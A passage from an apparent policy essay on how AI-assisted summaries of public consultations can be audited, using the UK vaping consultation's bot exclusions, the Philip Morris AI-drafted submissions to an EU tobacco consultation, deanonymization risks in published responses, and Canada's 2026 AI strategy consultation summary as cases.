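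The list of themes has had the least testing. According to DSIT's record, the early evaluation of this step used made-up responses. In the live Consult tests, officials began from Consult's own list, so nobody could see what list they would have written alone. Reviewers found that responses fitted no theme 4.5% of the time in the disability test and 14% of the time in the Scottish one, which is the best sign of a gap in the list. In the Scottish test, Consult used the "Other" label 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason.

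The Department for Transport did compare lists blind. Its tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, or 75%, and only 57% on the worst question. Half of the tool's themes matched none of the people's, though some of those may be real concerns that the people missed. The department relies on human reviewers to catch what the tool misses. The match rose to 90% when it compared the tool's first list with the one reviewers approved, but anchoring could also have raised that figure.

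### Who writes the list, and what the totals leave out

A critic can accept every total and still object that the important decisions came earlier, when someone drafted the statements or themes and so decided what could be counted. In the Scottish consultation, Consult had proposed one theme for all protected characteristics, such as age and disability. Officials reasonably split it into one theme for each because they needed the detail, but the change also affects the ranking. If 300 people mention a protected characteristic and the officials divide them evenly among six themes, a concern that might have come first becomes six concerns with 50 mentions each. The transport department's reviewers may also remove themes they consider unimportant for policy, so a concern that many people share can go uncounted.

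The other complaint is that a total leaves out the reasons people give in free text. Consult's themes are neutral by design, so "freedom of choice" covers people on both sides. In the bypass consultation, 60 residents wrote about drainage. "Drainage: 60" is a correct count, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of them reject the road even with better drains.

Supporters of counting can answer the first complaint by making the choice of themes visible. The council could publish its list before the labelling starts, let residents propose additions, and report how many responses fitted no theme. If outsiders can read the submissions, they can draw up a rival list and count again. If the six characteristics come first when combined and last when counted separately, readers would at least learn that the ranking depends on the list. There is no comparable test for a summary whose writer chose the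 themes and the emphasis in the same step.

A better list would also solve part of the second problem, because "would accept the road with better drains" and "would reject it even with better drains" are as easy to count as "drainage". Better still, the council could ask a closed question with those two answers, so that residents label themselves and no model can mislabel them. Officials would still have to read the text to find reasons that nobody foresaw. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* reports that when civil servants used ThemeFinder on 800 responses about digital inclusion, they found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the report. Such reading is compatible with the view, which only requires that the binding part be a count. An objection that one person makes can still deserve an answer, as American law already requires of federal agencies.

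It is harder to decide what such a count should bind, because the totals describe only the people who chose to respond, and that group can be lopsided. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through campaigns by four organisations. It merged campaign answers with the others where the questions matched and reported the rest separately. If the totals had decided policy, that choice about merging could have determined the outcome, and any group able to organise 20,000 supporters would have had a strong reason to do so.

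The Commission also published percentages for themes, with help from Consult. Among 361 people who explained an answer of "other", 19% mentioned nationalisation, 11% climate resilience and 10% holistic water management. The last two differ by about four people, a gap that a handful of wrong labels could explain. In its own guidance, the Department for Transport prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages, partly because respondents select themselves and partly because human coders also make mistakes.

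A count can therefore bind a decision only if the organisers know who was entitled to take part, as they do when they recruit a sample of the public and ask it to vote. In an open consultation, the count can bind the official report instead. A ministry could still reject what most respondents wanted, but it could not report that they had wanted something else.

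## Which records must be kept, and whether they can be published

Nobody can recount a consultation unless the ministry has kept the submissions and their labels. The other three views require different records. An auditor who refuses to trust the software needs the submissions and a published rule for judging the result. The test for justified representation also uses the submissions or, preferably, participants' votes, and doesn't require the prompt or the model. Readers who want to trace a sentence to its sources need far more, including the text of the submissions, the intermediate steps and any edits. A recount needs only numbered labels unless someone disputes a label and asks to see the text it describes.

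All four kinds of check fail if the set of submissions is wrong. In the bypass consultation, 60 residents wrote about drainage, and 40 of them reject the road even with better drains. Suppose those 40 all used a sentence from a neighbour's leaflet, and a spam filter deleted their submissions. A count of 20 submissions about drainage would then match the file, every link in the summary would lead to a real submission, and a list that ignores the 40 would leave out nobody on file.

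### What an outside check needs

These records would let an outsider check each stage of the bypass consultation:

| Record | Error that would go unseen without it |
|---|---|
| Submission as received | The web form cut off long answers, or staff "tidied" the wording |
| Time and channel | One script sent thousands of responses in an hour |
| Each exclusion and its reason | The spam filter removed real opponents |
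| Merged duplicates | 300 people who sent the same letter became one |
| Translations | "I'd accept the road if it spared the wood" lost its condition |
| Prompts | Staff told the model to stress points of agreement |
| Model version and settings | The provider changed the model halfway through, so similar answers got different labels |
| Intermediate outputs | Noise appeared in the batch summaries but not in the final text |
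| Human edits | An official deleted a theme that the model had found |

Organisers can easily overlook the time and channel of each response, and they can't reconstruct them later. *Perceptions and Interest in Healthy Longevity Medicine Among Adults in Nigeria* reports on an online survey run through Google Forms, which gave the researchers no IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) or response times, so they couldn't rule out that some of the 400 responses they analysed came from bots, or from one person with several email addresses. Such responses can distort results badly. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots and probable humans gave significantly different answers to 55 of 59 questions.

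A rule that an auditor can run is a better record of exclusions than a written reason. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes how researchers surveying people with long COVID turned their manual screening into code and applied it to every response. An auditor could run such code on the original file and compare the resulting exclusions with the recorded ones, which wouldn't be possible with a log that only has "spam" beside each deleted entry.

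Officials need to record which responses they merge, because merging similar responses and counting them separately can both be defended. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of individual vape users' responses to an Australian consultation contained text from an industry campaign's template. Merging those responses into one would treat a quarter of these users as a single person, while counting each one would reward the campaign for its organising. An auditor needs a list of the merged responses to work out the result both ways.

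Prompts and settings are more useful for explaining an error than for finding it. Anyone with the submissions and the finished text can show that the text omits the topic of noise, but they need the prompt to learn whether an instruction caused the omission. A saved prompt is weak evidence by itself, because whoever ran the model also kept the log and could have saved a prompt they didn't use.

### Checking the record before the result

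In elections, a compliance audit establishes whether an accurate count of the paper ballots would show who really won. Appel and Stark want officials to compare the number of ballots from each polling place with the number of signatures in its register, and to review the machines' event logs and voters' complaints. Officials also need a manifest, a list of how many ballots each box contains. They have to count the ballots themselves. If they took the numbers from the voting system, a box that staff had scanned twice or forgotten to scan would be wrong in the manifest too, and the manifest would not reveal the error.

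Georgia's 2020 presidential election shows what can happen without these checks. Joe Biden won the state by fewer than 12,000 votes, and state officials said that a hand count of all the ballots had proved the machines accurate. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, compared the hand count's paper tally sheets from Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, with the spreadsheet of the count's results. The state had posted images of 1,927 sheets, but the spreadsheet had only 1,916 rows for the county. Stark identified eleven sheets, with more than 3,900 votes, that were missing from the totals.

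Those eleven sheets favoured Biden by 706 votes, so adding them would not have changed the winner, and Stark found no sign of widespread fraud. But adding them would not make the count complete, because Georgia had no trustworthy inventory of its ballots. The first machine count included some ballots at least twice, and the machine recount some at least three times. In one precinct the hand count gave Donald Trump 243 election-day votes, the first machine count 193 and the machine recount 162. Publishing the tally sheets allowed an outsider to find the omission, but it could not make up for the lack of a trustworthy inventory.

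None of this work concerns consultations, so applying it to them is an inference. A council could use the web server's log, the mailbox and the post room to count submissions without relying on its analysis software. If it finds 9,600 web forms, 310 emails and 90 letters, the file the model reads should contain 10,000 submissions. If the file contains 9,960, somebody has to account for the missing 40. The council would also need to log every change to the file, limit who could change it, and record complaints from people whose forms failed to send.

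These steps can't detect a submission that changed before it reached the council. In 2026 the European Commission consulted the public on stricter tobacco rules. According to Dutch News' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026), Philip Morris put up posters in shops with a code that led to a writing tool. Users answered a few multiple-choice questions and could have the tool write a first-person response to send to the Commission. Dutch journalists ran some 65,000 responses through an AI detector. Dutch News reports that about 30% appeared AI-written, while the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking gives 35% in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026).

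The National Committee Against Smoking also reports at least 50 responses into which the tool had inserted objections to regulation that the user never picked. That is few compared with the roughly 22,500 responses that appeared AI-written, and many users may have agreed with everything they sent. Philip Morris says its campaign helped individuals take part in EU policy-making (Eunews, 2026). But for those whose responses were altered, the Commission could have stored exactly what arrived and still have the wrong record of what they chose, a weakness that touchscreen voting machines share.

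A record of the channel would at least let an auditor analyse the tool's responses separately. Deleting every response that an AI detector flags would be a poor substitute, because it would also remove responses from people who used a chatbot to help express their own views.

### The exclusions in the vaping consultation

Much depended on one exclusion rule in the British health department's vaping consultation, which ran from October to December 2023 and asked about smoking, youth vaping and enforcement. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the official response, confirms the figures that reached the press in 2026. The department removed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921. Of those who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions and 18% did not.

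Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied the removal in a paper for the journal *Tobacco Control*. They calculated that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

The department was probably right to remove the suspected bots. None of the flagged responses contained free text, and all but two answered only three of the consultation's 71 questions. More than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions. The department's published reason was that the data was "incompatible with the survey flow followed by genuine respondents", and that many responses were copies sent in rapid succession from a few IP addresses.

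But outsiders cannot check the department's account of the times and addresses. Maani and Gilmore asked for all the responses under the Freedom of Information Act, and the department refused because of the cost. When they asked for only the flagged responses, it refused again, treating the technical and demographic data as exempt under sections 24 and 31 of the Act, which cover national security and law enforcement. They eventually received a summary table and a file containing only the answers, and concluded that they could not verify the classification. The department may have had a good reason for secrecy, since a full account of its detection method would help the next campaign avoid detection.

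An auditor could have settled the matter privately with little work. Among the responses the department kept, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by roughly 17,000. Even if everyone it wrongly removed was an opponent, its mistakes could have reversed the majority only if about 17,000 of the 90,835 removed responses, or 19%, came from real people. In that case, the chance that 15 removed responses drawn at random would include none from real people is 0.81^15, or about 4%. An auditor who checked 15 such responses against the server logs and found that all were clearly automated would therefore have good evidence that the majority was genuine. The auditor would need the logs, which the department withheld, but would not have to publish them.

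The department also gave no weight in its policy decisions to 307 responses from people and organisations with declared links to the tobacco industry, citing a World Health Organization treaty. This exclusion is far easier to audit because the department summarised these responses and reported their results separately. Readers can see that they made up 1.1% of the total and that 64% of those who answered the question supported restrictions on disposable vapes.

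A high number of responses does not by itself justify excluding any of them. An opinion piece in The Critic argues that the 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on vape taxes need not be the result of manipulation, since 4.6 million people answered a consultation on daylight saving time in 2018. People respond in large numbers when a proposal affects their daily lives, and a careless filter would remove their responses along with those from bots.

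### The case against publishing everything

Publishing the records in full would make nearly every check possible, but it could harm the people who responded. A resident writing about the bypass may mention a child's asthma, their street and an employer who wants the road. Neighbours or the employer could then work out who wrote the response.

Deleting names doesn't prevent people from being identified. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and had an AI model search the web for it. The model found the work in six cases. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the works were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Participants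 had criticised colleagues and described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well redaction works. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each one was about. They then took a sample of the interviews whose subjects AI models could identify and masked the names, including those of places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

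That figure is probably too high for a consultation. Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves online, each interview contained about 800 words of answers, and the sample left out everyone the models had initially failed to identify. When they searched for matches to all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. But the same rate would expose 340 people in a consultation with 10,000 responses, and the risk grows as models improve and more information goes online. Wen and Li also tried replacing identifying details with plausible false ones, which halved the models' average accuracy. An auditor could hardly use such text, because the replaced details, such as a street or an illness, may be what the summary is supposed to report.

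Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold organisations' responses. A trade body that lobbies a ministry has little claim to the privacy owed to a resident with a sick child, and the ministry could publish its submission in full. The vaping consultation received responses from 896 organisations, but a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* that there were no plans to publish all their names. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments, uses responses obtained by a journalist, who requested only 13 in the hope of avoiding a refusal on cost.

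### What partial access still allows

A public body could release redacted text, let accredited auditors see everything in confidence, or publish the labels on each submission without the words. The table shows who could carry out each check:

| Check | Redacted text | Accredited auditors | Labels without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the totals | Anyone, if the labels come with it | Auditors | Anyone |
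| See whether a label fits the words | Anyone, unless the redaction hides the relevant detail | Auditors | Nobody |
| Find a concern that no label covers | Anyone, with the same limit | Auditors | Nobody |
| Test the removal of bots | Nobody, without times and addresses | Auditors | Nobody |

Auditors with full access can do all of this, but everyone else has to trust their findings. Appel and Stark want the public to be able to "verify, not merely observe" an election audit, and confidential access doesn't meet that standard. The secret ballot makes the standard easier to meet in elections, because officials can show a marked ballot without revealing who cast it. Free text is harder to publish because the words may identify the writer.

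A council could reduce the need for trust by letting the bypass's opponents choose one of the auditors. It could also publish a commitment to the full file, a short code that lets the auditors check that nobody has changed the data since then.

Labels are the safest of the three to publish, but they can identify people if they come with personal details. Wen and Li cite an older finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans.

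The best arrangement for most consultations is probably to publish some records and show others only to accredited auditors. The council could publish the labels, the number of exclusions for each reason, the prompts, the model version and the edits, after removing any quotations from residents. The auditors would see the residents' words and the server logs. Outsiders could then check the totals and challenge the prompts, and would rely on the auditors only to confirm what residents wrote and which responses were genuine.

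### What the law requires

In Britain, anyone can ask a public body for information under the Freedom of Information Act. The body can refuse if the search would cost more than a set limit or if an exemption applies, including one for personal data. The Act covers only information the body already holds, so a department that never saved its prompts has none to release.

Data protection law limits what the body may keep and publish. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a similar form in Britain, allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their stated purpose requires. It sets no fixed number of years, so a council that expects an audit should tell residents in advance how long it will keep their submissions and that auditors may read them. Health data and political opinions have extra protection, and publishing them generally requires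 explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

Text is exempt as anonymous only if no one could identify the writer by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. It is hard to argue that redacted interviews meet this standard when an attack to identify the interviewees costs 50 cents.

American practice is more open. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to post comments on proposed rules online as far as practicable, and they generally do, although they can withhold some personal details. Freedom of information laws don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic when they consult the public. The GDPR does cover their participants in Europe, who can demand a copy of their own data and compare it with what they sent. It doesn't give them a right to see anyone else's.

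### What evidence would settle how much must be public

Whether to publish the responses depends largely on whether the public would catch errors that auditors miss. A ministry could test this on an old consultation by planting known errors in the record, for example by deleting a few hundred opponents' responses, mislabelling a theme and merging a campaign's letters. Some teams would then get only the labels, others the redacted text, and others everything in confidence. If the teams with confidential access found nearly all the errors, there would be little reason to expose the people who responded. If the other teams found important errors that the confidential teams had missed, perhaps because someone with local knowledge noticed that a whole street was absent, the case for publishing the text would be much stronger.

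The privacy risk also needs measuring on real consultation responses, which are often much shorter than the interviews that Wen and Li tested. Researchers could try to identify volunteers from their responses at several levels of redaction. A ministry could also tell some people, chosen at random, that it will publish their answers and tell the others that only auditors will read them, then compare how many in each group finish the form and what they write. If tenants stopped criticising their landlords when they expected publication, a fully public record would be easier to check but would leave out some of the views the ministry had asked for.

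## Whether a written summary can be correct, and what Canada's AI consultation shows

In February 2026 the Canadian government published a summary of a large consultation along with the responses behind it, so outsiders could compare the two. The ministry in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had asked the public 26 questions in October 2025 about what a new national AI strategy should contain. The consultation was the largest in ISED's history, with about 64,600 responses from over 11,300 people and organisations. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports.

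### What ISED disclosed about its method

By December 2025, ISED was using its own AI platform to translate and summarise the comments, and Solomon promised to publish them once the work was finished (Karadeglija, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*, 2025).

According to ISED's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the commercial survey program SimpleSurvey analysed keywords, topics and sentiment, while language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages to ensure "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". ISED also acknowledges, in two consecutive paragraphs with almost the same wording, that it drafted the summary partly from the models' text, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

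The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* (2026), points out that ISED didn't publish its prompts, the criteria and thresholds for its categories, or its procedures for human review. Nor did it identify which sentences a model had written. The summary also gives no figures for how many people held any of the views in it. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, asked the minister's office how ISED had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file but did not answer the question.

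The 90% figure could mean that reviewers agreed with how the models categorized nine in ten responses, which would leave about 6,460 of the 64,600 in the wrong category. It could also mean that the models put nine in ten responses in a specific category, correctly or not. Either way, it measures how well the models sorted the responses. The models could have sorted every response correctly and still written a summary sentence that misrepresents what people said.

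### When the public's responses came out

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote in the week of the release that the government had posted the experts' reports but not the public's responses. He seems to have been mistaken. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) dates the summary to 2 February, and ISED (2026) lists the same publication date for the responses on the government's data portal, where it released them as a spreadsheet under an open licence. The summary directs readers to the portal, and Attard-Frost had described the spreadsheet's contents by 9 February.

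Critics could therefore start work at once. Teresa Scassa, a colleague of Geist's, argues that this openness made their criticism possible. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* (2026), she notes that nobody had to go through a long access request, and she wants immediate publication to become standard. In the British vaping consultation, by contrast, researchers had to make repeated requests and never received the technical data. Publication in Canada also carried a privacy risk. ISED removed the respondents' names, but according to Attard-Frost the file still contains descriptions of jobs and employers, and personal stories that could identify people.

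Scassa also warns that when a government explains its technical method, the result can look more objective than it is. ISED calls its own reporting "thorough, unbiased".

### What Geist's chatbots found in the expert reports

Geist uploaded the 32 expert reports to the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. After comparing the results with ISED's summary, he concluded that ISED had softened the experts' advice and created an "illusion of consensus". In his account, the experts warn that Canada does excellent AI research but fails to put it to use, partly because its government is slow, and they disagree about how soon and how broadly to regulate. ISED's summary instead gives each of eight topics a balanced set of aims and treats trust in AI as a shared goal.

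A difference between two summaries doesn't show which is wrong, and the difference here may come partly from the instructions given to the models. ISED used its models to identify common themes. Geist asked his for disagreements as well, so they were bound to report more of them. A good reason to publish ISED's prompts is that they would help show how much the instructions mattered.

The chatbot summaries also played down some disagreements. Michael Geist's *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote for him, describes a "striking level of consensus on diagnosis" and treats most of the disagreements as second-order. It concludes that the experts differ about the timing of regulation and that none of them really opposes regulation itself.

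Testing either summary requires reading the reports. For BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* (2026), a reporter read all 348 pages and found that the experts agreed about what was wrong but often disagreed about what to do. Daniel Debow, who chairs the organisation Build Canada, wants "lightweight" rules and opposes reviving the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that failed in Parliament. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wants an independent regulator and a ban on the riskiest uses. They disagree about what the law should contain, so ChatGPT's description of the dispute as a matter of timing looks wrong.

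The experts also disagree about grants to companies. Sonia Sennik, who runs the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, wants the government to prioritize buying companies' products over giving them grants. James Neufeld of the company Samdesk argues that grants often tie up talent in "zombie" companies that don't sell much. ISED's summary reports support for both better procurement and grants, so readers can't tell from it that some experts want one instead of the other.

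Geist overstates his case slightly when he writes that the government's summary doesn't engage with procurement. The summary returns to the subject several times and mentions "risk-averse purchasing". His main conclusion is still sound, and it rests on the reports themselves. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who had looked through some of the reports, came to a similar view without using Geist's summary. He says in BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* (2026) that the diagnosis is consistent "but the prescriptions are not".

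### What BetaKit's keyword count measures

One reporter can read 348 pages, but reading the 64,600 public responses at a minute each would take more than six months of full-time work. BetaKit staff counted keywords instead for *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* (April 2026). They took four themes from ISED's summary, used text-analysis software to help list words for each, and wrote a short program to find the entries containing those words.

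BetaKit reports that words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries, words about harms in 34.6% and words about productivity in 21%. Later in the same article, the figures are 35% for economic growth, 32% for ethical harms and 27% for environmental harms. BetaKit doesn't explain the difference. If the 34.6% covered both kinds of harm, about 90% of the entries that mention environmental harm would also have to mention ethical harm, which seems high. The 34.6% and the 32% more likely both refer to ethical harm and come from different versions of the word list. In that case, the gap between benefits and harms is either one percentage point or three.

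A keyword count can't support BetaKit's conclusion that Canadians are as concerned about the harms of AI as they are excited about its economic benefits, because it records which words people used and not which side they took. The answer "Privacy rules would strangle our start-ups" would count as concern about harm because "privacy" was on the list for harms, and "Automation will cost me my job" would count toward productivity because "automation" was on that list. "Environment" was one of the ten most common word families, but one of ISED's questions asked about the "business enabling environment", so some of those mentions probably aren't about nature.

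ISED's choice of questions also affected the totals. Seven of the 26 questions were about commercialising AI and helping companies grow, and three were about safety and public trust. Anyone who answers a question about attracting capital will probably write "investment", even if they dislike the idea.

It is also unclear what BetaKit means by an entry. It found more than 89,000 economic keywords in 35% of entries. That averages about four keywords in each of those entries if an entry is one answer to one question, or more than 22 if it is everything one person submitted. An entry is therefore probably a single answer, which would make the percentages shares of answers rather than of participants. The average participant gave 5.7 answers, and someone who answered all 26 questions could be counted 26 times.

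Finally, ISED's summary lists its themes in the order of the questionnaire, which ISED had fixed before anyone answered. The order is therefore not a ranking, although BetaKit suggests that ISED gave productivity too much prominence by listing AI adoption second.

The count does support the narrower conclusion that a summary would have been badly wrong if it hardly mentioned harm, since words about harm were nearly as common as words about benefits. ISED's summary easily avoids this error, because it reports worries about the environment, jobs, privacy or misuse under nearly every topic.

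### Which claims in a summary can be true or false

Geist and BetaKit each judge ISED's summary as a whole. It is easier to judge sentence by sentence, because its sentences make different kinds of claims, and the records can confirm or refute only some kinds.

| What the sentence claims | Example from ISED's summary | Whether the records can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody expressed a view | Proposals included "a sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm" | Yes |
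| A view was common | "Concerns were widespread about premature deployment" | Only if "widespread" stands for a number |
| One view ranks above another | Respondents emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training" | Only if there is a rule for ranking |
| People meant something, or would accept it | Participants stressed the need for "a balanced approach" | They can refute it but seldom prove it |

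A reader can confirm that somebody proposed a wealth fund by searching the spreadsheet until they find one such response. Showing that nobody did would take longer, since a respondent may have described the idea in other words, but it is possible. But claims that somebody proposed something are too easy to satisfy, because the 64,600 responses probably include one in favour of almost anything. A summary could be entirely true while reporting only eccentric opinions.

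A written summary could also leave out whole groups of people. ISED received almost 300 letters and papers outside the questionnaire. It summarised those from businesses, government bodies and non-governmental organisations, but omitted those from private individuals and academics without giving a reason.

Claims about how common a view was need a number, and ISED gives none. The English text uses "widespread" where ISED's French version, *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d’IA* (2026), uses "nombreuses", meaning numerous. If 500 of the 11,300 participants had raised these concerns, they would have been numerous but hardly widespread. The spreadsheet can't show which version is right until somebody decides how many people each word requires.

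The claim also needs to state its denominator. Suppose 3,000 people answered the questions about adopting AI, and 1,500 of them complained about premature deployment, each in one answer. They would be half of the people who answered these questions and 13% of all participants, and their complaints would make up 2% of all responses. All three figures would be correct, so a writer could pick whichever suited the argument.

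Some sentences in ISED's summary don't say how many respondents held a view. One says that respondents "agreed" that Canada must pair economic strength in AI with meaningful regulation. If that means all 11,300 participants, it is surely false, because a single dissenter would refute it. Checking whether most of them agreed would require counting the responses. ISED's claims about the experts are easier to check because there are only 32 reports. A reader could check in a few days whether "nearly all" of them called for reforms to help bring research to market, as ISED writes.

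ISED could also have made its claims about the public checkable, for example by stating that "widespread" meant at least a quarter of the people who answered the question. Labelling errors would still shift the totals, and readers would still argue about individual responses, but a claim that a view was widespread would be either true or false.

A summary of the consultation can be true or false only of the people who responded, so even a perfect count of the responses in ISED's spreadsheet couldn't establish what Canadians in general think. Over 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter criticising the consultation, and Scassa reports that the group behind the letter planned a boycott and set up its own consultation.

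Claims about rankings are even harder to judge, because ISED never asked anyone to rank anything. Ontario did in 2021, when it consulted on rules for its own use of AI. The Government of Ontario's *Developing Ontario's Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey Dataset* contains respondents' rankings of the actions the province had proposed. With that data and a published rule for combining the rankings, "respondents put this action first" is true or false in the same way as a claim about who won an election.

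Without rankings, a writer has to infer importance from frequency, and the order then depends on how the writer divides up the themes. In BetaKit's second set of figures, economic growth comes first with 35%. But if ethical and environmental harm were a single theme, it would appear in between 32% and 59% of entries and would probably overtake growth. Frequency is also a poor measure of what people care about most, because someone may mention privacy in passing and then write a page about losing their job. A reader could check ISED's sentence about critical thinking and technical training by looking for respondents who compared the two, but most probably never did.

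The claim most likely to influence policy is that participants wanted "a balanced approach", which ISED describes as promoting innovation while protecting sovereignty, ethics and public trust. BetaKit's totals can't confirm or refute this because they don't show how many entries mention both benefits and harms. The 35.6% of entries that mention benefits and the 34.6% that mention harms could be almost entirely the same entries, written by people who want growth and protection together, which would fit ISED's phrase. They could also be entirely different entries, with a third of the total coming from enthusiasts and another third from critics, which would fit BetaKit's headline calling the public "divided".

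With the spreadsheet, a reader could also count the people who individually asked for both. But two people who want balance may disagree about which aim should take priority when the aims conflict, for example when a new data centre would strain the local water supply. Unless they wrote about that choice, the records don't contain their answer, and the only way to learn it is to ask them.

The records can still prove a claim of this kind wrong. If someone wrote that hospitals should not use AI at all, a summary that counted them as a supporter of AI's "responsible integration" into health care would be false.

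### When every claim is true and the emphasis misleads

A critic can reply that a summary may mislead without containing a false claim. ISED wrote that stakeholders were "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". *Engagements on Canada’s Next A.I. Strategy* (2026), from the technology blog Pixel Envy, calls the passage "entirely accurate" but objects that its breezy tone gives the two sides similar weight. BetaKit's later count gives ISED some support, since words about benefits and harms were almost equally common.

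A clearer example is ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, which reports that more than 11,000 Canadians took part, "with representation across several industries and sectors", and lists information technology first, at 35%. Most readers would take this to mean that about 4,000 participants worked in technology. The full summary shows that only 1,860 participants named a sector and 645 of them chose technology, which is 35% of those who answered but under 6% of all participants.

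The same page lists its "key themes" as instructions, such as "Modernize regulations to prevent foreign dominance and protect creators", and an instruction can't be true or false. Readers will assume that respondents asked for this, but they can't tell from the page how many did or whether others objected.

Scassa also criticizes the emphasis of the summary's conclusion. ISED reports a "general consensus" that people will trust AI only if it is open, accountable and well governed, and lists certification, outside audits and AI education as ways to support this. Scassa finds this consensus rather convenient, because without a wider legal framework such tools amount to self-regulation. Earlier, ISED reports that many respondents demanded strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion doesn't mention penalties, although it includes strict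 liability laws, which Scassa overlooks. The "general consensus" may well be real, since people who want penalties probably want audits too. But a summary that reports only what everyone can accept leaves out what respondents disagreed about.

Most of these complaints can be restated as claims that someone can check. ISED could correct the 35% by adding "of the 1,860 who named a sector". It could also say in its conclusion that many respondents wanted penalties. Geist's complaint about money comes down to the omission of one true statement, that some experts want procurement to replace grants. A rule could require that statement, for example by making the summary report any conflict between recommendations from two or more experts. Such a rule would put into practice Noveck's demand that summaries preserve disagreement.

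Even after an auditor has checked a summary's claims, its tone remains unchecked. ISED writes that "skepticism runs deep" about supporting large Canadian AI companies. It could have written "some respondents were sceptical" about the same answers, and no auditor could call either version false. A government could ask one of its critics to write a second summary from the same checked claims and publish the two side by side. Readers would then see how much of their impression came from the facts and how much from the writing.

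### Whether a "flavour" is enough

Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in Canada's 2018 consultations on a digital charter, told BetaKit that she wasn't surprised by the level of detail in ISED's summary. In her view, such reports are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was" and of where policy is heading. ISED similarly cautions in its conclusion that its statements are summaries and not "a granular view" of the consultation.

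There are good reasons for this. Respondents chose whether to take part, so exact percentages would suggest more precision than the consultation could offer. A minister who wants ideas needs to know the range of concerns more than how often each one came up. If the report is only meant to give a flavour of the responses, the main requirement is that somebody expressed each view in it, and somebody probably did.

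But ISED claims much more than that, writing that its reviewers ensured "accuracy and comprehensive representation of all perspectives". The government has since used the consultation as evidence of what the country wants. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), launched on 4 June, Solomon calls the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". Nobody had seen the strategy during the consultation, so no count of the responses could show that people would accept it. The same document cites a survey in which 34% of Canadians thought AI was good for society and 36% thought it was harmful.

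ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a July 2026 discussion paper, is more careful. It cites the consultation alongside public polling to show that Canadians worry about privacy, jobs, false information and the environmental cost of AI. Polls of a representative sample can support a claim about Canadians, and the consultation can illustrate it.

A government that wants to give only a general impression of the responses can leave out percentages, as long as it avoids phrases such as "general consensus" and doesn't later cite the report as a mandate. If it wants to say what most respondents thought, it has to count them. This would take ISED little extra work, because its models have already sorted the responses into themes, and staff could print the number of people beside each claim. ISED could do this for its consultation on AI transparency,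 which closed on 23 September 2026. It told respondents in *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) that it might use AI tools to process their answers, and promised to publish another report on what it heard.

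## Whether the aggregation can be run again with the same result

If ISED gave its models the same 64,600 responses again, they would almost certainly write a different summary. How much that matters depends on what has to stay the same, and people use "reproducible" in at least three senses. If a council had a model summarise the bypass consultation twice, the two summaries might be identical word for word. They might make the same claims in different words, such as "most residents oppose the road" and "a majority are against the bypass". Or they might differ in content but lead to the same decision, for example if only one mentions noise but the council would drop the road after reading either.

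Software can instantly compare the wording of two summaries, but similar wording does not mean that they make the same claims. "Most residents oppose the road" and "Few residents oppose the road" differ by one word. Somebody has to read both summaries to tell whether their claims match, and careful readers may disagree. It is even harder to know whether both would have led to the same decision, since the council normally sees only one before it decides.

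### Why identical submissions give different texts

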